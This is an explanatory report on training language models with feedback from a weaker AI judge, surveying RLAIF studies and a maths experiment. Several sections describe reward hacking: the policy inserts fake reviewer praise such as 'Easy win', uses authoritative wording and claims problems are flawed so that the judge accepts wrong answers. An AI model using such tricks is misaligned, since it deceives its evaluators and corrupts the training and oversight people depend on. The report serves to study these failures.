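# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback when the evaluator is weaker than the model it trains

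## How does AI feedback train a model, and what makes an evaluator weak?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using another model's judgments as the reward. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Both methods are used after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and to follow instructions from worked examples. They make its good answers more frequent. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates that labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

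The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that evaluates its answers is called the judge. The method can be applied even if the judge is no more capable than the policy. Whether it then improves the policy is an empirical question, and a hard one to answer because "capable" can mean several things for a judge.

### The training loop

A round of training starts with a prompt, such as a maths problem or a long post to summarise. The policy, the language model being trained, writes two or more answers. It picks its words at random according to probabilities, so the answers differ, and some are better than others.

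In the standard version that Lee and colleagues describe, the judge receives two answers with instructions and must continue the text with "1" or "2". Software reads the probability the judge assigns to each continuation, which gives a graded preference, such as 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second. The order of the answers affects the result, especially with small judges, so Lee and colleagues ran every comparison twice with the answers swapped and averaged the two results. Developers collect these labels into a dataset and fit a reward model to it. The reward model is a separate model that takes a single answer and returns a number, which is higher for the sort of answer the judge preferred. It then scores answers in the judge's place, approximating the judge's preferences with less compute.

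Reinforcement learning uses those numbers to change the policy. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the quantity that training maximises as

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $r(x,y)$ its reward and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with its adjustable parameters $\theta$. The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy's probabilities drift away from those of a fixed reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Each sampled answer then moves the parameters by an amount proportional to

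$$\Big(r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\Big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$$

The factor on the right is the direction in which to shift the parameters to make answer $y$ more likely. The bracket sets the size of the shift and whether it goes in that direction or the opposite one. The expression does not include the true solution to the problem, so the answer's quality can affect the update only through $r$. A wrong answer with a high reward is therefore reinforced as strongly as a right one with the same reward.

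The reward model also becomes less reliable as training goes on. Developers fit it to answers the policy gave at the start, and training makes the policy's answers less and less like those. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale". Periodically collecting new labels and fitting a new reward model would fix this, but it takes time. Their shortcut, direct RLAIF, drops the reward model and has the judge rate each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The software averages the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. If the judge puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8, the score is 7.5. The software then rescales the score to lie between −1 and 1.

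In some later experiments, the judge gives a plain verdict instead. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sampled eight votes from the judge on each answer and used the average as the reward, so six favourable votes gave 0.75.

Direct scoring reduces staleness only in that the judge evaluates every new answer. The judge's parameters usually stay frozen while the policy's change. If the policy drifts towards answers that the judge scores wrongly, those errors directly affect the reward.

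Software can grade maths and programming tasks without a judge, by comparing a final answer with the known one or running the code against tests. A reward computed this way is usually called a verifiable reward. Known answers also make maths convenient for experiments on RLAIF. Experimenters can train the policy on a judge's rewards without using the answer key, then use the key to check what the policy has learned.

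### Reward hacking

Suppose the policy answers one maths problem eight times. Two answers are right and three are wrong but persuasive. The judge accepts these five and rejects the other three. If each accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and each rejected answer gets 0, the average reward is 5/8. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, scores each answer against the average of its group, so every accepted answer gets +0.375 and every rejected one gets −0.625, before rescaling. Training therefore makes all five accepted answers more likely, including the three wrong ones.

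Over many problems the effect can look like this (the figures are invented, and for simplicity the judge accepts every right answer):

| Per 100 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong, accepted | 10 | 36 |
| Wrong, rejected | 30 | 9 |
| Average reward | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| True accuracy | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| False positive rate | 10/40 = 0.25 | 36/45 = 0.80 |

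This is reward hacking, in which the policy learns to exploit the judge's errors and reward rises while true quality stays flat or falls. The judge is the same model in both columns, but its false positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) more than tripled because the mix of wrong answers changed. Testing the judge before training is therefore a rather poor guide to how reliable it will be during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a reward model can be accurate on average, but optimisation can still concentrate on the region where its errors are large and positive.

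A hacked answer can look normal. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter judge. The task was to find the total number of pictures drawn by Randy, who drew 5, Peter, who drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy, who drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly found 5, 8 and 28, but in its last line it added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge still gave the answer a reward of 0.82. This judge was nearly five times the policy's size, which suggests that hacking doesn't happen only to small judges.

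Researchers measure reward hacking in different ways, which affects how far their results can be compared. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies the term when acceptance rises between two points in training while correctness falls. By that definition, exploitable answers at the start of training are not enough to count as hacking. Three training cases all began with some, but one showed hacking throughout and another showed none because acceptance and correctness rose together. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tracks particular families of wrong answers. It records an event when the share of outputs that are wrong, accepted and in a given family is at least five percentage points above its starting value at two consecutive evaluations. Kenton and colleagues look for a decline in how well the judge's verdicts track the truth. A run in which reward rises while correctness stays flat could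 count as hacking under the last two definitions but not the first.

### What "weak" can mean

People often call a judge weak because it has fewer parameters than the policy. Others mean that it solves fewer of the problems when it has to answer them itself. Training depends on whether the judge can tell the policy's right answers from its wrong ones. Size, problem-solving ability and the ability to judge answers often go together, but they should be treated as separate properties.

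Checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by hand means trying one prime after another, but checking the proposal "89 times 97" takes one multiplication. A judge that could never have found the factors can still assess anyone else's attempt perfectly, so its failure rate as a solver would not show how well it judges. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses factorisation as its example of this asymmetry, which is a large part of why a weaker model might be able to supervise a stronger one.

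Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one. A judge without reference books can check the stated date of a battle only if it knows the date, in which case it could have answered the question itself. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study that found no advantage for checking on a set of factual questions, and another that documents cases where models were better at generating answers than at checking them. Its own experiments with made-up facts found an advantage for checking, but only at a certain stage of exposure to the data.

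Even in maths, the advantage of checking over solving can shrink, depending on what the judge has to decide. Kenton and colleagues asked their judges only whether the final answer was correct. Finding a flaw in the reasoning doesn't settle that, because flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer. To be sure, the judge has to work out the answer itself, which makes checking as hard as solving.

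### Measuring a judge

The true positive rate is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. Neither it nor the false positive rate means much alone. For example, a judge that rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero but is useless for training. If the judge gives a graded score, the experimenter also has to choose a cut-off for acceptance, and a stricter cut-off lowers both rates. Wang fixes the cut-off so that the judge accepts 80% of right answers at the start, then tracks the false positive rate.

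AUC (the area under the curve that plots the rate of accepting right answers against the rate of accepting wrong ones) does not require choosing a cut-off. It is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) works on plain verdicts and compresses all four possible outcomes into one number:

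$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ is the number of right answers the judge accepts, $b$ the number of wrong answers it accepts, $c$ the number of right answers it rejects, and $d$ the number of wrong answers it rejects. An MCC of 1 means the judge's verdicts always match the truth, 0 means they are unrelated to it, and −1 means they are always wrong. In the invented example above, MCC falls from 0.80 to 0.35. Kenton and colleagues chose MCC partly because accuracy is misleading when most answers are right or most are wrong. If the policy is right 95 times in 100, a judge that accepts every answer is 95% accurate even though it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

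Both measures describe a judge on a particular set of answers, so they change when a different policy writes the answers, even if the judge stays the same.

### How far the meanings come apart

Size is the poorest guide of the three. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 29 models could reproduce mathematicians' marks on 200 solutions by leading models to recent competition problems. It scored them by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, so guessing earns 50. On whole solutions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B scored 83.85, while Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, with more than three times as many parameters, scored 57.04. Those two models come from different developers with different training methods, which could explain the gap. But scores didn't rise steadily with size within a single family either. Alibaba's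 Qwen2.5 scored 55.67 with 7 billion parameters, 63.40 with 14 billion and 61.06 with 72 billion. The weaker judges on this test marked nearly every step as correct, which is the kind of error that matters most for training.

The link between solving and judging is more contested. *S2J* (Sun, Yu et al., 2025) found that models which solve more problems also judge better on average, and that judging accuracy rose to around 95% when the prompt included the right answer. The paper concludes that solving ability is the bottleneck. Yet the same models misjudged answers to between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they could solve.

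*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges on three datasets to see whether a judge that answers a question correctly is also more likely to grade someone else's answer to that question correctly, after controlling for whether that answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 judge-dataset combinations and never passed 0.5. The paper interprets this as near independence, which seems too strong to me because its own averages across models show the two abilities rising together. A more modest reading that fits both papers is that a model's solving score partly predicts how well it grades overall, but is little help in predicting whether it will grade any one answer correctly. All 11 judges also overestimated how many answers were correct, by between 11 and 22 percentage points on average.

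Lin and colleagues used relatively strong models to judge answers written by weaker ones, the reverse of the arrangement this report covers. Zhou and colleagues come closer, since they used 15 models in both roles. Judges rejected fewer of a stronger model's wrong answers, so the same judge is in effect weaker when it evaluates a stronger model. They also found that a judge's ability to solve problems closely matched its ability to judge answers only on problems of medium difficulty. On easy problems, extra solving ability adds almost nothing to judging, and on hard ones it seems to help only past a threshold.

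Wang reports a small case in which the three meanings of "weaker" give different answers. One judge had 0.6 billion parameters and the other 1.5 billion. On 200 problems, the smaller judge solved 58.5% and the larger 60.5%, a difference of four problems. When both judged the same policy's answers, the smaller had the higher AUC, 0.702 against 0.677. The smaller judge is therefore clearly weaker by size, about equal at solving problems, and if anything slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC difference has no error range, so it can't reliably rank the two judges. The case still shows that "a weaker judge" is an incomplete description of an experiment unless the reader knows what the experimenter measured.

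### Why the judge may be the weaker model

When a developer is about to train a new model, the strongest candidate for judge is usually its most recent model, which is available and whose behaviour it already knows. Kenton and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, call this a natural way for the development of very advanced AI to proceed. A judge is needed for tasks that have no answer key to check against, such as summarising long documents or open-ended research.

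Lee and colleagues got their results with judges at least as large as the policy. A developer who uses last year's model as the judge can't be sure it will stay stronger than the policy, even if it starts out stronger, because training improves the policy while the judge stays frozen. In the DeepMind experiment, the policy was slightly worse than its judge at solving the problems at first, but it overtook the judge after a small amount of training.

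## How strong were the evaluators in the studies that established RLAIF?

The studies that made RLAIF a standard method date from 2022 to 2024. Their judges were at least as capable as the policy at the start of training, so these early successes did not cover cases where the judge starts out clearly weaker. Because the models are now old, the studies' figures are a poor guide to what a current judge can do.

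### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced RLAIF in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without people having to label harmful answers by hand. Their earlier assistants, trained on human preferences, often gave canned refusals to sensitive questions because the raters had rewarded evasive answers.

Training had two stages. The first began with a model already trained with human feedback to be helpful. This model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then went through four rounds of criticising each answer against a written principle and rewriting it. Anthropic then trained a separate model to imitate the revisions, and this model became the policy for the second stage.

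In the second stage, the policy wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts. The judge chose the less harmful answer according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. In the basic version, the judge was a model trained only to predict text, with a few worked examples in its prompt. In another version, the judge was the helpful model from the first stage, which reasoned step by step before choosing.

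The main runs trained policies with 52 billion parameters. The judge was evidently the same size, since Bai and colleagues describe the labels as coming from "the language model itself" and check the calibration of the 52-billion-parameter model's labels. The judge and policy differed in what Anthropic had trained them to do after pretraining.

The researchers tested such judges by giving models of several sizes 438 pairs of replies and asking which reply was more helpful, honest or harmless. Larger models did better, and step-by-step reasoning improved their results further. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human preferences. The judge in the main runs was therefore probably slightly less accurate than the human-trained reward models it was meant to replace.

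The reward model still relied partly on human labels, since it learned from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness as well as the 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. The helpful model that wrote the revisions had also been trained on human preferences. The experiment therefore showed that AI labels could replace human ones for harmlessness, but it didn't test whether they could do so for helpfulness.

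Crowdworkers rated the resulting policies as more harmless than policies trained on human labels for both goals. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the crowdworkers were told to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one when both were harmless, while the human labels were collected earlier and probably rewarded evasion.

Even with a judge of equal size, too much training caused problems. Some policies became overly harsh, and others added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. Bai and colleagues attribute this to over-optimising the reward. The judge that reasoned step by step also made the policy's answers extreme, because it was almost certain of nearly every choice. Limiting its stated probabilities to between 40% and 60% prevented this.

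The paper presents AI supervision as promising only if the supervisor's capability grows in proportion to that of the model it supervises. It does not test what happens when the supervisor's capability grows more slowly.

### A large judge and a small one

Constitutional AI mixed human and AI labels, so it couldn't show how AI feedback compares with human feedback on the same task. Lee and colleagues made that comparison with Google's PaLM 2 models. They trained the Extra-Small version as the policy and usually used the Large version as the judge, so a strong judge was training a much smaller model.

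Human raters compared each trained policy with the baseline, which was the same small model after it had learned to imitate example summaries. They preferred the policies at these rates:

| Training method for summaries | Preferred over baseline | Estimate at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 73% | 61% |
| AI feedback, Large judge | 71% | 59% |
| AI feedback, Extra-Small judge | 68% | 59% |
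| Direct scoring, Extra-Small judge | 74% | 65% |

The right-hand column estimates the results for summaries of equal length, because training made the summaries longer and people tend to prefer longer ones. The Large judge's policy averaged 164 characters per summary, against 132 for the baseline. Lee and colleagues made the estimates by fitting a statistical model of how length affected the raters' choices. Adjusting for length removed at least half of the margin over 50% in the first three rows, but all four policies still beat the baseline.

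In conversation tasks, AI feedback also worked about as well as human feedback for helpfulness and better for harmlessness. Raters preferred the policy trained by the Large judge over the baseline in 63% of helpfulness comparisons, compared with 64% for the policy trained on human feedback. They rated 88% of that first policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback and 64% for the baseline.

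The third row of the table is the most relevant to weak judges, because the Extra-Small model was a much worse judge than the Large one. On pairs of summaries, PaLM 2 Large agreed with human preferences 78.0% of the time, Small 73.8% and Extra-Small 62.7%. Guessing would give 50%, and people agree with each other on this dataset about 73% to 77% of the time. When the same summaries were shown in swapped order, Large chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, Small in 21% and Extra-Small in 56%. When Extra-Small did this, it chose whichever summary came second 99% of the time.

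A judge this biased can still provide a useful signal because the researchers averaged its preferences over both orders. If it gives summary A a probability of 0.9 when A comes second but only 0.2 when A comes first, the average is 0.55, which still slightly favors A. A reward model trained on many such labels can then learn the judge's consistent preferences. The reward model trained on Extra-Small's labels agreed with people on 66.4% of held-out pairs, compared with 74.2% for Large's labels and 79.3% for human labels.

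The two judges' policies had the same length-adjusted score, but the measurements are too coarse to show that the judge's quality hardly matters. The unadjusted gap between 71% and 68% fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). In another experiment, what appears to be the same Large-judge set-up scored 67% instead of 71%, so a difference of a few points could come from the raters.

Lee and colleagues' other experiment points in the opposite direction. They gave the Large judge two prompts, which produced 76.1% and 78.0% agreement with people. Raters preferred the policy trained on the labels with higher agreement in 59% of direct comparisons, or 55% after adjusting for length. This is a surprisingly large effect for a two-point difference, given that a 15-point gap between the Large and Extra-Small judges had made little difference. However, the reward model used to train the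 losing policy was the more accurate one, at 77.9% against 74.2%. Each experiment compared only two policies, so neither establishes how much a judge's accuracy matters.

### The same model on both sides

In the run on helpful conversation with direct scoring, the judge was the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model at some point in training) as the initial policy. Raters preferred the trained policy's replies to the initial policy's in 66% of comparisons, so by the end the policy was writing better replies than its judge could. This is the closest Lee and colleagues came to using a weak judge, but the gap between policy and judge developed during a single run and was probably small compared with the gap between two generations of models.

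The final result also depended on more than the judge's reward. For each run, the researchers took four checkpoints with high rewards, asked an off-the-shelf language model to compare their answers with the baseline's, and read about a dozen examples before choosing a checkpoint. They also removed stray punctuation from the ends of summaries because they thought the policy might have learned to add it through reward hacking. These precautions were sensible, but they could hide a run in which the judge's reward kept rising after quality had started to fall.

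### How much of the gain came from a stronger model

Lee and colleagues got their main result with a judge much larger than the policy, so the feedback might simply have passed on some of the larger model's ability. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on open models in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*.

ShareGPT, a popular dataset of examples for a policy to imitate before it trains on feedback, contained answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while developers often used the stronger GPT-4 as the judge. The policy therefore did not learn from the stronger model until the feedback stage, so researchers could credit the feedback with an improvement that better examples would also have produced.

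The researchers trained several base models, including Llama and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters, in different ways on the same prompts. One version of each model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts. Another imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and learned from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%. A third imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. The feedback stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy to favour the preferred answer in each pair without fitting a separate reward model.

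The researchers scored every policy by how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions. Feedback from GPT-4 raised this win rate by more than 10 percentage points for some base models and by much less for Llama 7B. But imitating GPT-4 matched or beat the feedback method for every base model. When GPT-4 provided both the examples and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The researchers found the same pattern with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4. The result is more convincing because the same model judged answers in training and in the final test, which should have favoured the policies trained on its feedback.

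Sharma and colleagues tested whether Llama 7B's gain was small because its answers gave the judge too little to choose between. They swapped the preference data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, and found that the choice of base model affected scores far more than whose answers the judge had compared. Llama 7B scored 45.0% with preferences over its own answers and 47.6% with preferences over Mistral's. Mistral scored 71.1% with its own and 68.5% with Llama's.

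A synthetic example helps explain why imitation can win. It has 100 possible answers, ranked by their true reward. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. One policy imitates 500,000 of the teacher's answers. The other learns from 500,000 pairs of the student's own answers, with the better one always labelled correctly, so the judge makes no mistakes. The best policy that the feedback method can reach is

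$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_s(a)\,\exp\!\big(r(a)/\beta\big)$$

where $\pi_s(a)$ is the student's initial probability of giving answer $a$, $r(a)$ is the reward learned from the labels, and $\beta$, here 0.1, limits how far the policy can move. The method multiplies the initial probabilities, so an answer that starts out extremely rare tends to stay rare. To take invented figures, suppose an ordinary answer starts at 5% and an excellent one at one in a hundred million, with a learned reward higher by 1. The excellent answer's relative probability rises by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, yet it remains some 230 times less likely than the ordinary one.

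In the synthetic example, feedback improved the student but left it well behind the policy that imitated the teacher. Lowering $\beta$ would let the student move further, but would also let it exploit errors in the learned reward. The student rarely produces anything excellent for the judge to reward, which limits what it can learn from feedback regardless of the judge's ability.

A strong policy may already produce excellent answers fairly often, so its progress under a weak judge depends on whether the judge can rank those answers above the rest. Imitating the judge is also less attractive, since its answers would usually be worse than the policy's own. The finding that imitation does as well as feedback therefore doesn't carry over to weak judges, but it does make the gains from strong judges poor evidence of what a weak one could achieve.

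The finding also doesn't cover all RLAIF. Lee and colleagues' Extra-Small judge improved a policy of the same size without feedback from a stronger model. This may be because the examples were weak in that case too. The baseline had learned from human-written Reddit summaries, and raters preferred summaries from the policy trained by the Large judge to the human-written ones in 79% of comparisons. Even a mediocre judge may be able to help a policy improve on such examples.

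### Models that reward themselves

A model that judges its own answers can, in principle, get better at judging as it gets better at answering. Yuan, Pang and colleagues tried this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) with the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 example evaluations, chosen because they agreed with human rankings.

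In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. The researchers paired the answers with the highest and lowest average scores and trained the model on these pairs using DPO. The improved model then served as both writer and judge in the next round, so the judge was never more than one round behind the policy.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) later repeated the procedure for more rounds on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. It also tested a variant in which the model compares pairs of its own judgments and learns from the better one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by a GPT-4 model. "Start" is the model before it learned from its own scores.

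| Experiment | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, self-rewarding | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B, self-rewarding | 25.47 | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 |
| Llama 3 8B, with training on judgments | 25.47 | 27.85 | 32.66 | 35.45 | 39.44 |

Only the Llama 3 figures are adjusted for answer length, so figures can be safely compared only within a row or between the two Llama 3 rows. The 70-billion-parameter model gained about five points in each of its two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues report that its judging improved too. The smaller model's gain fell from 4.5 points in the third round to 0.6 in the fourth.

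*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* attributes the slowdown to ordinary self-rewarding doing little to train the model to judge, even as it trains the model to answer. The variant in the third row kept improving, which is consistent with that explanation. However, it trained on judgments only in the first two rounds, so its four-point gain in the last round came without new judge training.

Results were less encouraging in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), where a Llama 3 model that judged its own answers had a win rate of 20.30% after one round, 21.80% after two and 16.86% after three. The paper reused the same prompts in every round and suggests that new ones might have reduced the drop. Yuan and colleagues expected the benefit to level off eventually.

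The 70-billion-parameter model improved on most types of instruction but not on mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their training mainly helped the model make better use of knowledge it already had. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise describes existing self-rewarding methods as performing poorly in mathematics.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines the reward as $\log\pi_t(y|x)$, the log-probability the current model assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$. Training then shifts probability towards the answers to which the model already gives the highest probability. This helps if its most likely answer is usually right, but reinforces the mistake if the model is confidently wrong. The definition is a simplification, because in practice model judges write out an assessment and a score. But a model that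 misunderstands a problem could easily make the same mistake when it grades its own answer.

Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method also relied on an outside model. They had Anthropic's Claude 2 compare answers from successive checkpoints to decide when to stop each stage of training. Lee and colleagues likewise used a model other than the judge to help choose which version to keep.

### Stronger, equal and weaker judges

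The best evidence for RLAIF comes from judges stronger than the model they train. Human raters found that a small policy trained with feedback from a much larger judge did about as well on summaries and helpful conversation as one trained with human feedback. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that training the small model to imitate the stronger one might have worked just as well, at least for following instructions.

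Training with judges about as strong as the policy also improved summaries, conversation and harmlessness. On these tasks, the starting model probably wrote good answers some of the time and could often recognise them. The runs were short, several relied on outside checks to choose a checkpoint, and self-rewarding did not clearly improve performance in mathematics.

None of these studies started with a judge weaker than its policy. PaLM 2 Extra-Small was a poor judge by absolute standards, but it was judging a policy of its own size. The same-checkpoint run and the self-rewarding rounds let the policy move slightly ahead of its judge, which shows that training doesn't fail as soon as the judge is weaker. They don't show how far ahead the policy can get before the judge's errors outweigh its useful signal. Later experiments tested this directly, mostly on maths problems with known answers,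 by continuing to train the policy after it had overtaken its judge.

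## What happens when a model outgrows its judge during training?

Kenton and colleagues ran one of the most direct tests so far, using competition maths. Their policy improved until it could solve more problems than its judge, then got worse while its reward kept rising. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov ran the other close test, using creative writing, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026). They found that a policy twice the size of its judge could do very well or start declining early, depending on how they had trained the judge.

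### Gemini 2.5 Flash and a smaller judge

The policy in the DeepMind experiment was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash already trained on worked examples. The judge was the public version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller and less capable model, and its parameters did not change during training. The problems came from a private dataset resembling the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Kenton and colleagues trained the policy on half of them and kept the other half for validation.

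The policy reasoned about each problem in private, then wrote a solution for the judge. The judge decided whether the final answer was correct, with instructions to ignore persuasive language and to reject any solution that relied on an advanced theorem without proving it. The reward did not use the answer key.

To check how weak the judge was, the researchers had it attempt each problem once. It solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy, which they had chosen because it had more room to improve, started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

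| Model | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Policy trained on the judge's rewards, at its peak | 72.6% |
| Policy trained on the answer key, at its peak | 77.3% |

The policy was therefore about six percentage points more accurate than its judge before it began to decline. The performance gap recovered was about 56%, with the judge's own accuracy as the baseline and the answer-key peak as the ceiling. A judge can evidently train a policy to solve problems better than the judge itself does, at least for a while.

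After the peak, accuracy fell but the reward kept rising. The judge's MCC, which measures how well its verdicts match the truth, fell steadily as the policy learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

The 72.6% figure is a best case, because the researchers used the answer key to find the peak. A developer working on a task with no answer key would see only the rising reward and couldn't tell from it when to stop. The 72.6% figure pools three runs with different random seeds, while the answer-key figure comes from a single run.

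The experiment didn't include a judge as strong as the policy at its peak, so it can't show how much of the decline came from the judge's weakness. In a post about the results, Kenton and colleagues say that a policy trained alone learned to exploit the judge in every set-up they tried. They suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws, however intelligent the source is.

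### What the policy learned

The policy's most common trick was to write comments in the voice of the judge or an opponent. According to its prompt, an opponent would check its solution, although these runs had no opponent. Such comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The policy also used authoritative language, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes claimed that the problem was flawed.

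In one late example, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the one on top. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch.

The policy reasoned that any combination of letters 1 to 7 could still be waiting, which gives $2^7=128$ possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 would always come next. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it might arrive partway through the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of $k+1$ places or be absent, so the right count is

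$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704$$

The policy followed its wrong answer with imagined reviews, including a remark that the opponent "can't find flaws" and the phrase "Easy win." The judge restated the argument and accepted it.

The judge's responses also changed during training, even though its parameters didn't. They shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge increasingly repeated the policy's steps without checking them. The policy had learned to write solutions that the judge scrutinized less.

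Another experiment helps explain why these tricks spread so widely. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. The policy trained on the answer key now did much better on the training problems than on new ones, which suggests it had partly memorised them. This gap grew much less for the policy trained on the judge's rewards. The researchers conclude that fooling the judge carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. Any solution can include a comment claiming that the judge is convinced, whereas a method for counting typing orders helps only with related problems. So even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could affect the policy's behaviour on many others.

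### A weaker judge and two failed fixes

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. It could no longer work through most problems, and the policy exploited it much faster. The judge was still the same model, so this variant tests the quality of the judging without changing the judge's size or training. Wang later compared judges of different sizes to separate the effect of a judge's own weakness from the effect of its distance from the policy.

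In other runs, the prompt told the policy to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. With the standard judge, training overrode this instruction and accuracy recovered to a similar peak. With the weakened judge, the misleading prompt slowed the reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the policy spent roughly the first 20% of training learning to disregard the prompt. By then its rewards were already high, so it had less to gain from fooling the judge.

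Two attempts to make judging easier failed. In the first, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem, and the one it preferred received a reward of 1 while the other received 0. A correct solution was supposed to expose the mistakes in a wrong one. Instead, the policy exploited the judge faster than before because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. The format also gives a wrong solution the full reward when both are wrong. This was a preliminary test on the full dataset, without separate validation problems.

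The second attempt required the policy to write its solution in short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary runs and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues speculate that following the format used up some of the policy's capacity for mathematics. Adding a trained opponent to criticise each solution worked better. It raised the peak to 74.7% and largely prevented the later decline.

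All of these runs used closely related models from one generation. At the peak, the policy was about six points better than its judge at solving problems, and even the answer-key policy was less than 11 points ahead. The runs don't show what happens when a new model starts training well ahead of its judge. It might need less help from the judge to reach good answers, but it could also find persuasive wrong answers sooner.

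### Creative writing with judges of many sizes

Raychev and colleagues varied the sizes of both models, which the DeepMind team did not. Because stories have no answer key, Raychev's team first built a gold evaluator, a reference model for measuring quality. They trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, using 21,000 pairs of stories, each pair written for the same prompt. The model agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

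This evaluator then labelled about 22,000 further pairs. The researchers used its labels to train judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained one version of each judge to imitate the labels and give only its choice. They trained the other to write out its reasoning before choosing, using reinforcement learning that rewarded a final choice that matched the label.

The policies had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. At each step they wrote new pairs of stories, and the judge compared each pair in both orders. If its two choices contradicted each other, the software discarded the pair. The remaining pairs trained the policy with an online version of DPO, so the preferences were always about the policy's latest stories.

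Every ten steps, the gold evaluator compared stories from different points in training. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A policy whose rating is $d$ points higher than another's should win a comparison with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of comparisons, and 400 points about 91%.

Larger judges generally helped, even well above the policy's size. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and answer-only judges, the average rating over each run's five best checkpoints was 1,467 for a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 for 8 billion and 1,630 for 14 billion. But the top-rated configuration, at 1,645, paired an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge. Although its 15-point lead over the next best is too small to mean much, a policy twice its judge's size clearly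 did well by this measure.

The same policy did much worse with a reasoning judge of the same size, averaging 1,402 over its five best checkpoints. The table shows the results of increasing the policy's size while keeping the judge at 4 billion parameters. The runs lasted about 460 steps.

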